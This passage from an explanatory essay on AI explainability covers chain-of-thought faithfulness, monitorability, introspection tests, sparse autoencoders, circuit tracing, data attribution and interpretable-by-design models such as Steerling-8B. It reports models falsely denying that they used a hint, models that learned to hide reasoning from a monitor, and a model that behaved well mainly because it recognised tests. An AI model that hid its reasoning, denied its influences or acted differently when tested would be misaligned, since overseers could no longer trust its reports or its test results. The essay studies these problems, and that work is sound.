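Suppose p is 10% when the model sees neither the hint nor the reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint. If p rises to 30% when only the hint is added, the direct effect is 20 points. If p rises to 50% when only that reasoning is added, the indirect effect is 40 points. For the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three models on all three sets of questions, although the reasoning never mentioned the professor. When data attached to the question revealed the answer directly, the direct effect was usually larger, which suggests that the models had mostly written reasons for an answer they already had.

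These results show that such reasoning sometimes affects the answer. But they don't help a reader who wants to know why the model chose its answer, and in one respect they make the omission of the professor's opinion worse. That opinion shaped the argument, which shifted the answer, but the reader sees only an argument that appears to stand on its own. The reader would therefore wrongly expect the same answer without the professor's opinion.

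Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many texts omit the hint because they lack room for it. They generated 128 texts per question and estimated how often at least one in a group of 16 would mention the hint. For the professor hint, at least one did nearly 90% of the time with one model, but less than half the time with the other two. The extra attempts made little difference for their other hints, and a user normally gets only one text. Chen and colleagues also found that texts that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, which is hard to reconcile with a lack of room.

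An explanation may leave things out, but that doesn't excuse a false denial. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" even though the question contained a hint and they used it.

### When the model needs to write things down

A stronger defence of written reasoning is that a model may need it to reach the answer. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. It can add 36 and 59 within that limit, but for a long calculation it may have to write down intermediate results and read them back. If it can't reach the answer any other way, the text must contain information that the answer depends on. The hint experiments provide little evidence about such tasks, because a hint supplies an answer and makes the reasoning unnecessary.

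Experimenters can check whether a task is of this type by cutting the written reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it, then seeing whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023. Young reports that the effect on the answers varied substantially from task to task, so the same model can need its reasoning for some questions but not others.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend reading models' reasoning for signs that they intend to misbehave, alongside other safety methods. They warn that this monitoring will miss some misbehaviour and may not remain possible. It is a less demanding use of the reasoning than explanation, because a monitor can catch a plan to delete files without a full list of its causes.

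Models may come to rely less on written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models which predict text better after pretraining can also reason better without writing anything down. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems, including through their visible reasoning, are weakening.

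Developers may be able to counteract this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model's reasoning for being informative about its output. This helped with three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to shorten its reasoning and one that had learned to hide things from a monitor. In models without such damage, the training made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. But a text can be highly informative about which answer is coming and still omit the reason for it. For example, a reader could predict exactly what the next step would produce from the made-up cosine of 0.8.

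### Testing self-reports against known facts

To test whether a model can report on itself, researchers need cases where they already know the correct report. One way is to ask about behaviour they can observe. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes training the model Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to certain prompts with random words chosen by the experimenters, who therefore knew the correct answers. They then asked it questions that had not appeared in training, such as "What will my first word likely be?" The model learned to give the right words, but the test covers only which words the model will write, not how it produces them.

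*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* points out that conversation alone can't distinguish real introspection from a made-up account. Anthropic's researchers therefore tested a model's reports about its internal states by creating those states. They found the pattern of internal activity that represents a known concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated task, and asked whether the model noticed anything. If they had added the pattern for bread and the model reported an intruding thought about bread, the report was correct.

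Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the change about one time in five, according to IBM's *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts*. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false alarms, so the models were not simply answering yes every time. The ability came largely from the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. These results are evidence that the models have some access to their internal states, but detecting a foreign pattern is a different skill from describing how they add numbers. A method that misses four cases out of five is also of little use to someone who needs an explanation.

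Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried to teach the skill directly. They ran experiments on a model and trained a copy of it to state the results in words. In one experiment, they gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with an added line such as "Hint: A", then removed the line and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. About half the answers changed.

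Before the extra training, Qwen3-8B predicted the exact result in 8.9% of cases, and it rarely predicted any change. After training, it was right in 83.4% of cases on new questions. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 58.1% after training on the same task.

The team also tested predictions about the model's internals. For example, they copied part of the model's internal activity from a run on "Rome is the capital of" into a run on "Paris is the capital of" and recorded whether the output changed from France to Italy. The trained copy of Qwen3-8B predicted such results exactly in 64% of cases, Llama in 54%, and the untrained Qwen in 5%.

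Li, Guo and colleagues attribute the advantage over Llama to privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals to describe itself. But in a third task, where models described patterns of activity inside Llama 3.1 8B, the earlier Llama 3 8B did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters did worse on most measures. The advantage may therefore come from having similar internals, whether or not they are the model's own. The descriptions used as correct answers in this task came from an automated labelling method that makes mistakes, so they are a weaker standard than the results of removing a hint.

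These explanations describe the original model, but they are written by the copy, which training has changed. If a company deployed the copy, the copy's explanations of its own answers would strictly be about the original model. The researchers accept this because they want to explain existing models, and they advise checking any self-description against direct experiments on the model when the stakes are high.

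## Explanations by internal mechanism

Li, Guo and colleagues recommend checking self-descriptions with experiments from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out the steps by which a network turns an input into an output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a November survey of the field, counts an analysis as mechanistic if it examines a model's internal parts and intervenes on them to establish what causes what.

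If a loan application records income and savings only as yes (1) or no (0), a program that multiplies the two gives the same output as one that takes the smaller number, so only someone who can look inside can tell them apart. The parts of a neural network are not labelled, and most of the work is finding parts that perform a recognisable operation, such as multiplication.

### Features as directions

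At each layer, a network represents its input as a list of numbers called activations, one per neuron. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers think this happens because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. On this view, each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and the activations are a sum of a few of these directions, each multiplied by a strength. Researchers call these directions features. They are internal to the network, unlike the input features income and savings.

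Suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three concepts, with the directions (1, 0) for money, (0, 1) for rivers and (0.6, 0.8) for Spanish text. The activations (0.6, 0.8) could equally mean Spanish text at strength 1, or money at 0.6 together with rivers at 0.8. Researchers usually assume that few concepts are present at a time, which favours Spanish text, the reading with the smaller total strength (1 instead of 1.4).

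In practice, nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns them from a large collection of activations. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list of strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a learned direction and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

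The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) expanded 2,304 activations from one layer of Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B into 73,728 features.

To label a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and ask a language model what those texts have in common. They then check whether a language model can use the label to predict where else the feature is active. Neither this check nor the autoencoder's training measures what the original network does with the feature.

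### Copying a state from one run to another

A circuit is a set of connected internal components thought to be responsible for most of what a model does on a particular task. Researchers often use activation patching to find out which components belong to it. Wang and colleagues described the best-studied circuit, which is in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". The following example uses invented numbers to show how activation patching works for one component.

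1. Run the model on this sentence and save all its internal states. Record the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Suppose this gap is 3.
2. Run the model on an altered sentence in which Mary buys the flowers, so that the right answer is "John". Suppose the gap is now −3.
3. Run the altered sentence again, but overwrite one component's state with the state saved in step 1, and let the later layers continue from there. Suppose the gap is 1.5.
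4. Calculate how much of the difference the copied state restored:

share restored = (patched − altered) / (original − altered) = (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 75%

The component therefore carries much of the information that distinguishes the two sentences. The test can't detect a component that does the same thing for both, such as one that recognises that a name should come next.

The direction of copying also matters. Suppose the loan program that multiplies income by savings runs on an original applicant at (1, 1) and an altered one at (0, 0). Copying the original income into the altered run still gives 1 × 0 = 0, and the same goes for savings. Copying either 0 into the original run reduces the output from 1 to 0. An engineer who only copied original values into the altered run, one at a time, would conclude that neither number mattered.

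To test a whole circuit, researchers leave its states alone and replace the states of everything else, for example with their averages over sentences containing other names. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the score that Wang and colleagues used:

circuit score = (gap with only the circuit intact) / (gap in the full model) × 100%

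At 100%, the circuit alone reproduces the full model's gap.

### Graphs of a replacement model

A large model has too many components and connections to patch by hand. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method Anthropic used to trace the addition of 36 and 59. The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the output of a layer's neurons from their input instead of reconstructing activations. In the cross-layer version, a feature found at one layer can also contribute to the output of later layers.

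Substituting these features for the neurons produces a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure.

A replacement that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular output, so the team corrects it separately for each prompt. They add error terms that supply whatever the features failed to predict. They also reuse the original run's attention values, which determine how much information each word draws from earlier ones. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the original's output, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

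The team reads an attribution graph from the corrected model. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow is

strength = (activity of the source feature) × (weight from source to target)

A source with activity 2 and weight 0.5 contributes 1 to its target, and the target's total input is the sum of the contributions from its incoming arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the software removes those with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the share of the behaviour explained falls by about 20%.

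In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activating features for their initials, which support a feature for saying "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The team suspects that it mainly affects attention, which the method does not explain. The graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why it moved.

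A graph can also oversimplify the model's computation. On a prompt about which country Copenhagen is in, a version of the method with separate transcoders for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer version collapses the repeated Copenhagen features into early ones, and the reinforcement disappears from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this simpler graph is unfaithful if the original model does use the reinforcement.

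### Several circuits for one behaviour

Readers of such a graph may assume that it shows *the* mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's usual criteria single out one explanation. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could try every possible circuit.

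They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted the neurons' activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

The team also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for groups of neurons that matched their intermediate steps. They tested each match by changing a step in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and comparing the outputs. They found 159 ways of matching steps to neurons in which the outputs always agreed, including some for each algorithm, so these interventions did not settle which algorithm the network used.

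When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one either.

These counts probably overstate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small random noise the team added, so a circuit has few cases to reproduce. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate, at least up to four gates. But the problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

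They also consider the reply that uniqueness doesn't matter, because if several circuits all predict a model's behaviour and let engineers control it, any of them will do. This is a good answer for an engineer who wants to make a change she has already tested. It is less help to someone who reads a circuit to predict what the model will do in a new situation, because two circuits can give the same results on every test so far and different ones there, as the two loan programs do at (0.5, 0.5).

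### What happens to the rest of the model

Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for their GPT-2 circuit. Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that the score depended partly on how the researchers had disabled the rest of the model. Replacing individual connections instead of whole components raised the score, and in one version the median was well over 100%. Using replacement states from a single other sentence instead of averages lowered it. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one.

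The scores also varied widely between sentences. The middle half spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but poorly describe what the model does with many individual sentences.

Miller and colleagues explain the dependence with a tiny model that software had compiled from a known program, so they did not have to reverse-engineer it. At each position in a text, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Setting that connection to zero breaks the model, but replacing its value with the one from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every text. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit by the first test but not by the second.

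Both results are correct, but they depend on whether keeping track of positions is part of the task, which the researcher has to decide. Once Miller and colleagues matched the "true" circuit to the type of replacement, three automatic search methods recovered it perfectly. A circuit score is therefore informative only alongside the interventions used to compute it, and Madsen and colleagues require the same of feature scores. The GPT-2 results are now old, but in November 2026 Barez and colleagues still listed evaluation among the field's most pressing open problems.

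### Readable features in random networks

Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps by randomising a network's parameters. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random parameters. They then had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder, and tested whether the labels helped it recognise where the features were active.

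In the largest model, the labels worked about as well for the random versions as for the trained one. As a control, the team fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, and the labels then did little better than chance. The difference between trained and random versions was clearer in the smaller models.

A network with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations may still preserve much of the structure of its input. If the word "river" appears in a text, some pattern in the activations will usually correspond to it, and an autoencoder can find that pattern. A label can therefore accurately describe when a feature is active without being evidence that the network learned the feature or uses it. In random networks, features at every layer mostly responded to one word or a few. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words,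 as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse in 2026, leaving the language model trained and making part of the autoencoder random. In one version the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values, in another the encoder did, and in a third the directions could move only a limited distance. The results were close to those of fully trained autoencoders:

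| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Labels that predict where features are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Single features that match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This is less damaging than it looks, because the rest of each autoencoder was still trained. In the third version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. This allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start, so a direction could still move a long way towards a real concept.

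The team's test on artificial data is harder to dismiss because the correct directions are known. They generated activations from 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common, which is a problem for anyone looking for something a model rarely does. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the task is possible in principle.

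### Testing predictions inside the model

Defenders of these methods can reply that labels and graphs are only hypotheses, which researchers can test on the original model. A label predicts when a feature is active. Researchers can also suppress the feature to see whether it has any effect, a test that requires access to the model's internals.

Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs this way. When the model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", the graph shows two parallel paths. One leads from the words "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, and the other from the name to basketball. If this is right, suppressing either path should make "basketball" less likely but leave the other path mostly intact, and it did. In the addition example, one result matched and another did not. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98,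 as if the model had added 9 and 9, but suppressing those for "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6.

More systematically, the team compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same change in the corrected replacement and in the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged more with each further layer. A claim that one feature activates another in the next few layers is therefore safer than one that traces a chain of features through the whole model.

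These correct predictions from incomplete explanations are good evidence that the graphs capture something real, but they don't show that the graphs are complete or unique. Barez and colleagues warn that claiming an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than claiming to have identified the behaviour's mechanism.

### How complete an explanation needs to be

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has stopped aiming to reverse-engineer models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced the team's move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems where researchers can measure whether a method helps. Nanda presented the change in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team finds near-complete reverse-engineering "far out of reach", but does not think others should abandon that goal.

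*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case in which partial understanding of a model was useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but it had also become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Researchers found a direction in its activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did not need to identify a circuit to do this, and the result showed that the original tests had been misleading, although it does not explain how the model chooses its behaviour.

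The same team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to improve their reconstructions. It had predicted that classifiers built from a few readable features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The team now thinks it would have learned more, and sooner, by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes its graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps behind an output. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers were still divided in November 2026 over whether to pursue complete explanations. Some want tools that can monitor and steer models without complete understanding, while others, such as Gao, advocate a complete causal account even if it takes substantial resources.

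If the bank tells a regulator that a particular internal feature for postcodes does not affect refusals, it can test that claim by suppressing the feature. To show that postcodes play no part in refusals at all, it would have to rule out every other place where the model might represent them, which a partial graph can't do.

### Connecting components to inputs and training data

Mechanistic methods developed largely apart from those that explain outputs by input features or training examples. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that all three address one problem. Each takes an output and gives every part of something a score for its influence on that output. The parts are input features, training examples or internal components, and the techniques correspond closely:

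| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Internal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a part and compare outputs | Covering part of an image | Retraining without an example | Activation patching |
| Average over combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use gradients | Integrated Gradients | Influence functions, TracIn | Attribution patching |
| Fit a weighted sum | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

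Zhang and colleagues hope that progress on one kind of attribution will carry over to the others, but known weaknesses will probably carry over too. For example, SHAP hides interactions between features by averaging over combinations of them, and there is no reason to expect Neuron Shapley to avoid this.

The answers aren't interchangeable, even though the mathematics is shared. A component's score measures how much it contributed, not what it computed. Components with equal scores might multiply numbers, compare them or look up a stored answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also try to describe these operations and how they fit together.

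Zhang and colleagues treat training data attribution and mechanistic methods as related, but Barez and colleagues do not count attribution as mechanistic, because it usually relies on gradients or text searches and credits a behaviour entirely to the data, ignoring the computation in between. They still include it in their survey, partly because researchers increasingly combine the two. Researchers can analyse a model's internals to form an idea of where a behaviour came from, then search the training data to test it.

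Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, combine them in a single calculation. They change an influence function in two ways. They replace the loss on a query with a measure of how well one component does its job, and they calculate everything using only that component's parameters:

score = −∇(loss on the training example)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇(component's performance)

Here H is the curvature of the training loss for those parameters. A positive score means that training on the example should improve the component.

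Chen and colleagues mainly studied induction heads, components that continue a repeated pattern. If a text has mentioned "Marta Ruiz" and the word "Marta" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "Ruiz". They retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters through the period when these heads form. Removing the highest-scoring examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating those examples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random examples had almost no effect. Many of the high-scoring examples were repetitive fragments of code, XML or LaTeX, and one was a meaningless string of repeated letters.

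These experiments test the causal claim directly, which few studies of training data do. The heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the high-scoring examples, so these examples affected when the heads formed more than whether they formed. Saying that a head exists because of certain documents would therefore be wrong.

The models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt also rose and fell with the heads. Chen and colleagues regard this as causal evidence that the heads support that ability. The evidence is suggestive, but repetitive text might also have trained other components that contribute to the ability.

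Their method needs a known component, and for most behaviours nobody has found one. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, therefore trace how training examples influence a simple approximation of the behaviour. They studied how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, refuses requests. They kept 75 of the 12,288 features of a sparse autoencoder, each more active on either harmful or harmless requests, and fitted a weighted sum of them to predict how likely the model was to answer "I can't".

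For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, they took a single training step and estimated how the weights in this sum would change. The step can change the weights by altering how active the features are, or by altering the probability of refusal when the features stay the same. One example, which taught the model to refuse to write a story about murdering a warthog, strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for violent scenes, as expected. It also strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for religious and ethnic groups, and weakened the link between refusal and a feature for copyright permissions.

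The stand-in is a poor copy of the model, however. Its predictions of whether the model would refuse were correct in only 64–70% of cases. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, it was right 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always predicting the more common outcome. An explanation of how an example changes this sum may therefore explain little about how the example changes the model.

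Habibi and colleagues also removed fine-tuning examples whose main effects seemed unrelated to their content, then retrained the model. The model handled 84.0% of requests correctly when people made the final selection and 80.0% when an automatic rule did, compared with 79.5% after training on all 200 examples. The team did not compare these results with removing the same number of random examples, so the gain may have come from the size or mix of the remaining data. Before any fine-tuning, the model handled 85.0% of the requests correctly but refused only 74% of the harmful ones, compared with 96% after the filtered training.

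## Models built so that the explanation is part of the computation

To explain a finished network, someone has to work out what its parts do. A developer can avoid some of that work by building a model that people can read. The bank's weighted sum is such a model, because the bank can explain a decision with the same formula it used to make it.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models instead of explaining unreadable ones. By an explanation she means a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Her argument has four steps:

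1. If an explanation matched the model on every input, it could replace the model, and nobody would need the original.
2. An explanation too simple to replace the model must therefore be wrong for some inputs.
3. The user can't tell which inputs those are. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, the case in front of her may belong to the other 10%.
4. She can therefore trust neither the explanation nor the model, so high-stakes decisions need models that people can read.

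If a short list of rules makes all the same decisions as a bank's neural network, the bank can switch to the rules and lose nothing. But the rules may not describe how the network reached those decisions. Similarly, "take the smaller number" gives the same answers as multiplying when both inputs are 0 or 1, but it does not describe how a program that multiplies works.

Rudin makes this point herself, using COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica imitated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not seem to be linear, and it may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. ProPublica's imitation may therefore have shown a dependence on race that COMPAS does not have, the opposite of the error in Lakkaraju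 and Bastani's bail experiment, where an imitation hid a model's use of race.

The second step holds only for explanations that try to predict every output. "With a high income, you would have got the loan" predicts one output, and it can be true while leaving out nearly everything about the model. SHAP scores are also correct by their own definition. Rudin answers that many such methods produce "summaries of predictions", and that people should call them that instead of explanations. This concedes that a summary can be true, but it can still be useless. She shows two heatmaps of the same husky photograph, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost identical. Even if both correctly show which parts of the photograph the network used, neither explains why its output was "Siberian husky".

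Whether the third step holds depends on access to both the imitation and the model. The bank can check whether they agree on the same application, but the applicant usually can't.

The inference from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the model is weaker, because a hospital that has tested a model on thousands of patients has some reason to rely on it even if the explanations are poor. The conclusion also requires readable models to be accurate enough, since few patients would want one that missed more tumours, and the four steps don't establish this.

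### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. One of her examples is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
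- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County in Florida, these rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. A form that long is also prone to mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one.

The rules look handwritten, but an algorithm called CORELS found them by minimising

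share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

COMPAS is a weak baseline because experts designed it by hand instead of training it on data. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is better evidence. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models did just as well as black boxes on the data, and one of them won a prize.

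Rudin explains why an accurate simple model so often exists by pointing to what she calls the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy is close to the best. Many models can fit a limited amount of data about equally well, so this set may be large and varied, in which case it probably includes a simple model. The bank's weighted sum, the program that checks income first, the one that multiplies and the one that takes the smaller number all belong to such a set. They make the same decision for all four kinds of applicant, so they are equally accurate on records of past loans, and the bank may as well use the one it finds easiest to read.

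This is a reason to look for a simple model, but no guarantee of finding one. Rudin only suspects that large Rashomon sets are common, and she helped build both CORELS and the FICO prizewinner. She acknowledges that readable models take more expertise and computation to build. Her main policy proposal would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists, so it doesn't depend on how common such models are. A milder version would make sellers report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

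### Photographs and documents

Unlike a table of data, a photograph has no columns that are meaningful on their own, so Rudin's group built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. The network chooses the species from a weighted sum of these similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. The similarities determine the answer, but a neural network calculates them, and a reader can't see why it rates two heads as similar.

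Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts Rudin's criticism of post-hoc methods but points out that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. He proposes using language models to read the documents and put the result into words, while leaving the reasoning to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with explicit probabilities linking them. For a benefit claim, the language model would propose values for variables such as income and residency. The Bayesian network would calculate the chance that the claimant is eligible and send inconsistent values back to be rechecked. The claimant could then challenge a particular variable or link.

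Leonelli describes translating text into variables as an unsolved problem. If the language model misread a payslip in a way that fitted the rest of the file, the readable part would compute correctly from a wrong value. The design also requires people to list the relevant variables in advance, which they can't do for a general chatbot.

### How Steerling-8B splits a score

In August 2026, Guide Labs tried to make a general language model partly interpretable. Its Steerling-8B builds on the concept bottleneck, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. A concept bottleneck model first estimates how strongly the input shows certain named concepts, then computes its output from those estimates. A fixed list of concepts can't cover everything in a text, so Steerling-8B has other channels for the rest.

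Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag millions of passages, grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts, and trained a classifier to label the whole training corpus with them. Steerling-8B then learned from 1.2 trillion tokens of this text. For each token, its main network produces a list of 4,096 numbers, called the hidden state. An ordinary language model would convert the hidden state directly into a score for every possible token. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

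hidden state = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + residual

Each concept has a fixed direction, which the model multiplies by an activity between 0 and 1. The model has 101,196 unlabelled concepts, whose directions it learned without preassigned meanings. The residual is what remains after subtracting the labelled and unlabelled concepts.

A token's score is calculated by multiplying each entry of the hidden state by the matching entry in the token's list of weights and adding the products. This operation is linear, so the contributions of the hidden state's parts add up to the full score. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 2) and the weights for "court" are (2, 1), which gives a score of 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. If the concept "law" has direction (4, 0) and activity 0.5, it supplies (2, 0) and contributes 4. If the unlabelled concepts supply (0.5, 1), they contribute 2. The residual is the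 remaining (0.5, 1), which contributes the other 2.

The split is exact, but it would be exact for any concepts at all. Suppose the model had wrongly activated "cooking", with direction (0, 4), instead of "law":

| Contribution to the score for "court" | "Law" active | "Cooking" active |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled concept | 4 | 2 |
| Unlabelled concepts | 2 | 2 |
| Residual | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

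The residual always makes up the difference, so a correct total does not show that the concepts are the right ones. The model has to learn the right concepts in training, which rewards it for activating the concepts that the classifier found in a passage and for keeping the residual small. The team also tried removing the residual in a smaller model, so that everything had to pass through the concepts, but kept it after accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, fell from about 36% to 31%.

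Unlike a post-hoc label for a feature, the split still gives the exact effect of deleting one part on a score. If an engineer deletes the contribution of "law" and leaves the other parts alone, the score for "court" falls by exactly 4, so the explanation meets the agreement condition with no error for this intervention. This guarantee covers only one score at one position, not how a whole answer would change, because each new token affects the hidden states that follow.

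### What it costs

The concept module makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. Across seven tests, the base model averaged 51.6, roughly 10% below the 57.8 average of six open models of similar size that took 2 to 16 times as much compute to train. The best of the six scored 67.3. After it was trained to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 on six tests, about a quarter below the average of five comparable models.

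These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the concepts, because the models also differ in data, compute and design. To measure that effect, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models on the same data, with and without the module. The module caused a small loss of efficiency that did not grow with compute. This trend may look somewhat better than it is, because the list of concepts stayed the same size throughout. The module held about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, which put them at a disadvantage that larger models did not share.

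### What remains unexplained

The split begins at the hidden state, after 32 layers of an ordinary neural network have processed the text. Another small network then computes how active each concept is. A reader can see that "law" raised the score for "court" but not how the model detected that the passage was about law. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and say their guarantee does not cover every neuron or attention head.

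They report that concepts account for 87.6% of the size of the scores in the base model and 89.3% after instruction training, with the residual accounting for the rest. These figures combine labelled and unlabelled concepts, so they don't show how much of a prediction comes from concepts whose meaning people fixed in advance. In the example, the figure would be 75% whether "law" contributed 4 and the unlabelled concepts 2, or the other way round.

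The labels can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its contribution would be numerically exact, but a reader who relied on the label would misunderstand it. To check the labels, they had a language model rate how well the tokens that each concept favours match its name. The average rating for the base model was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means a partial match and 4 means mostly matching.

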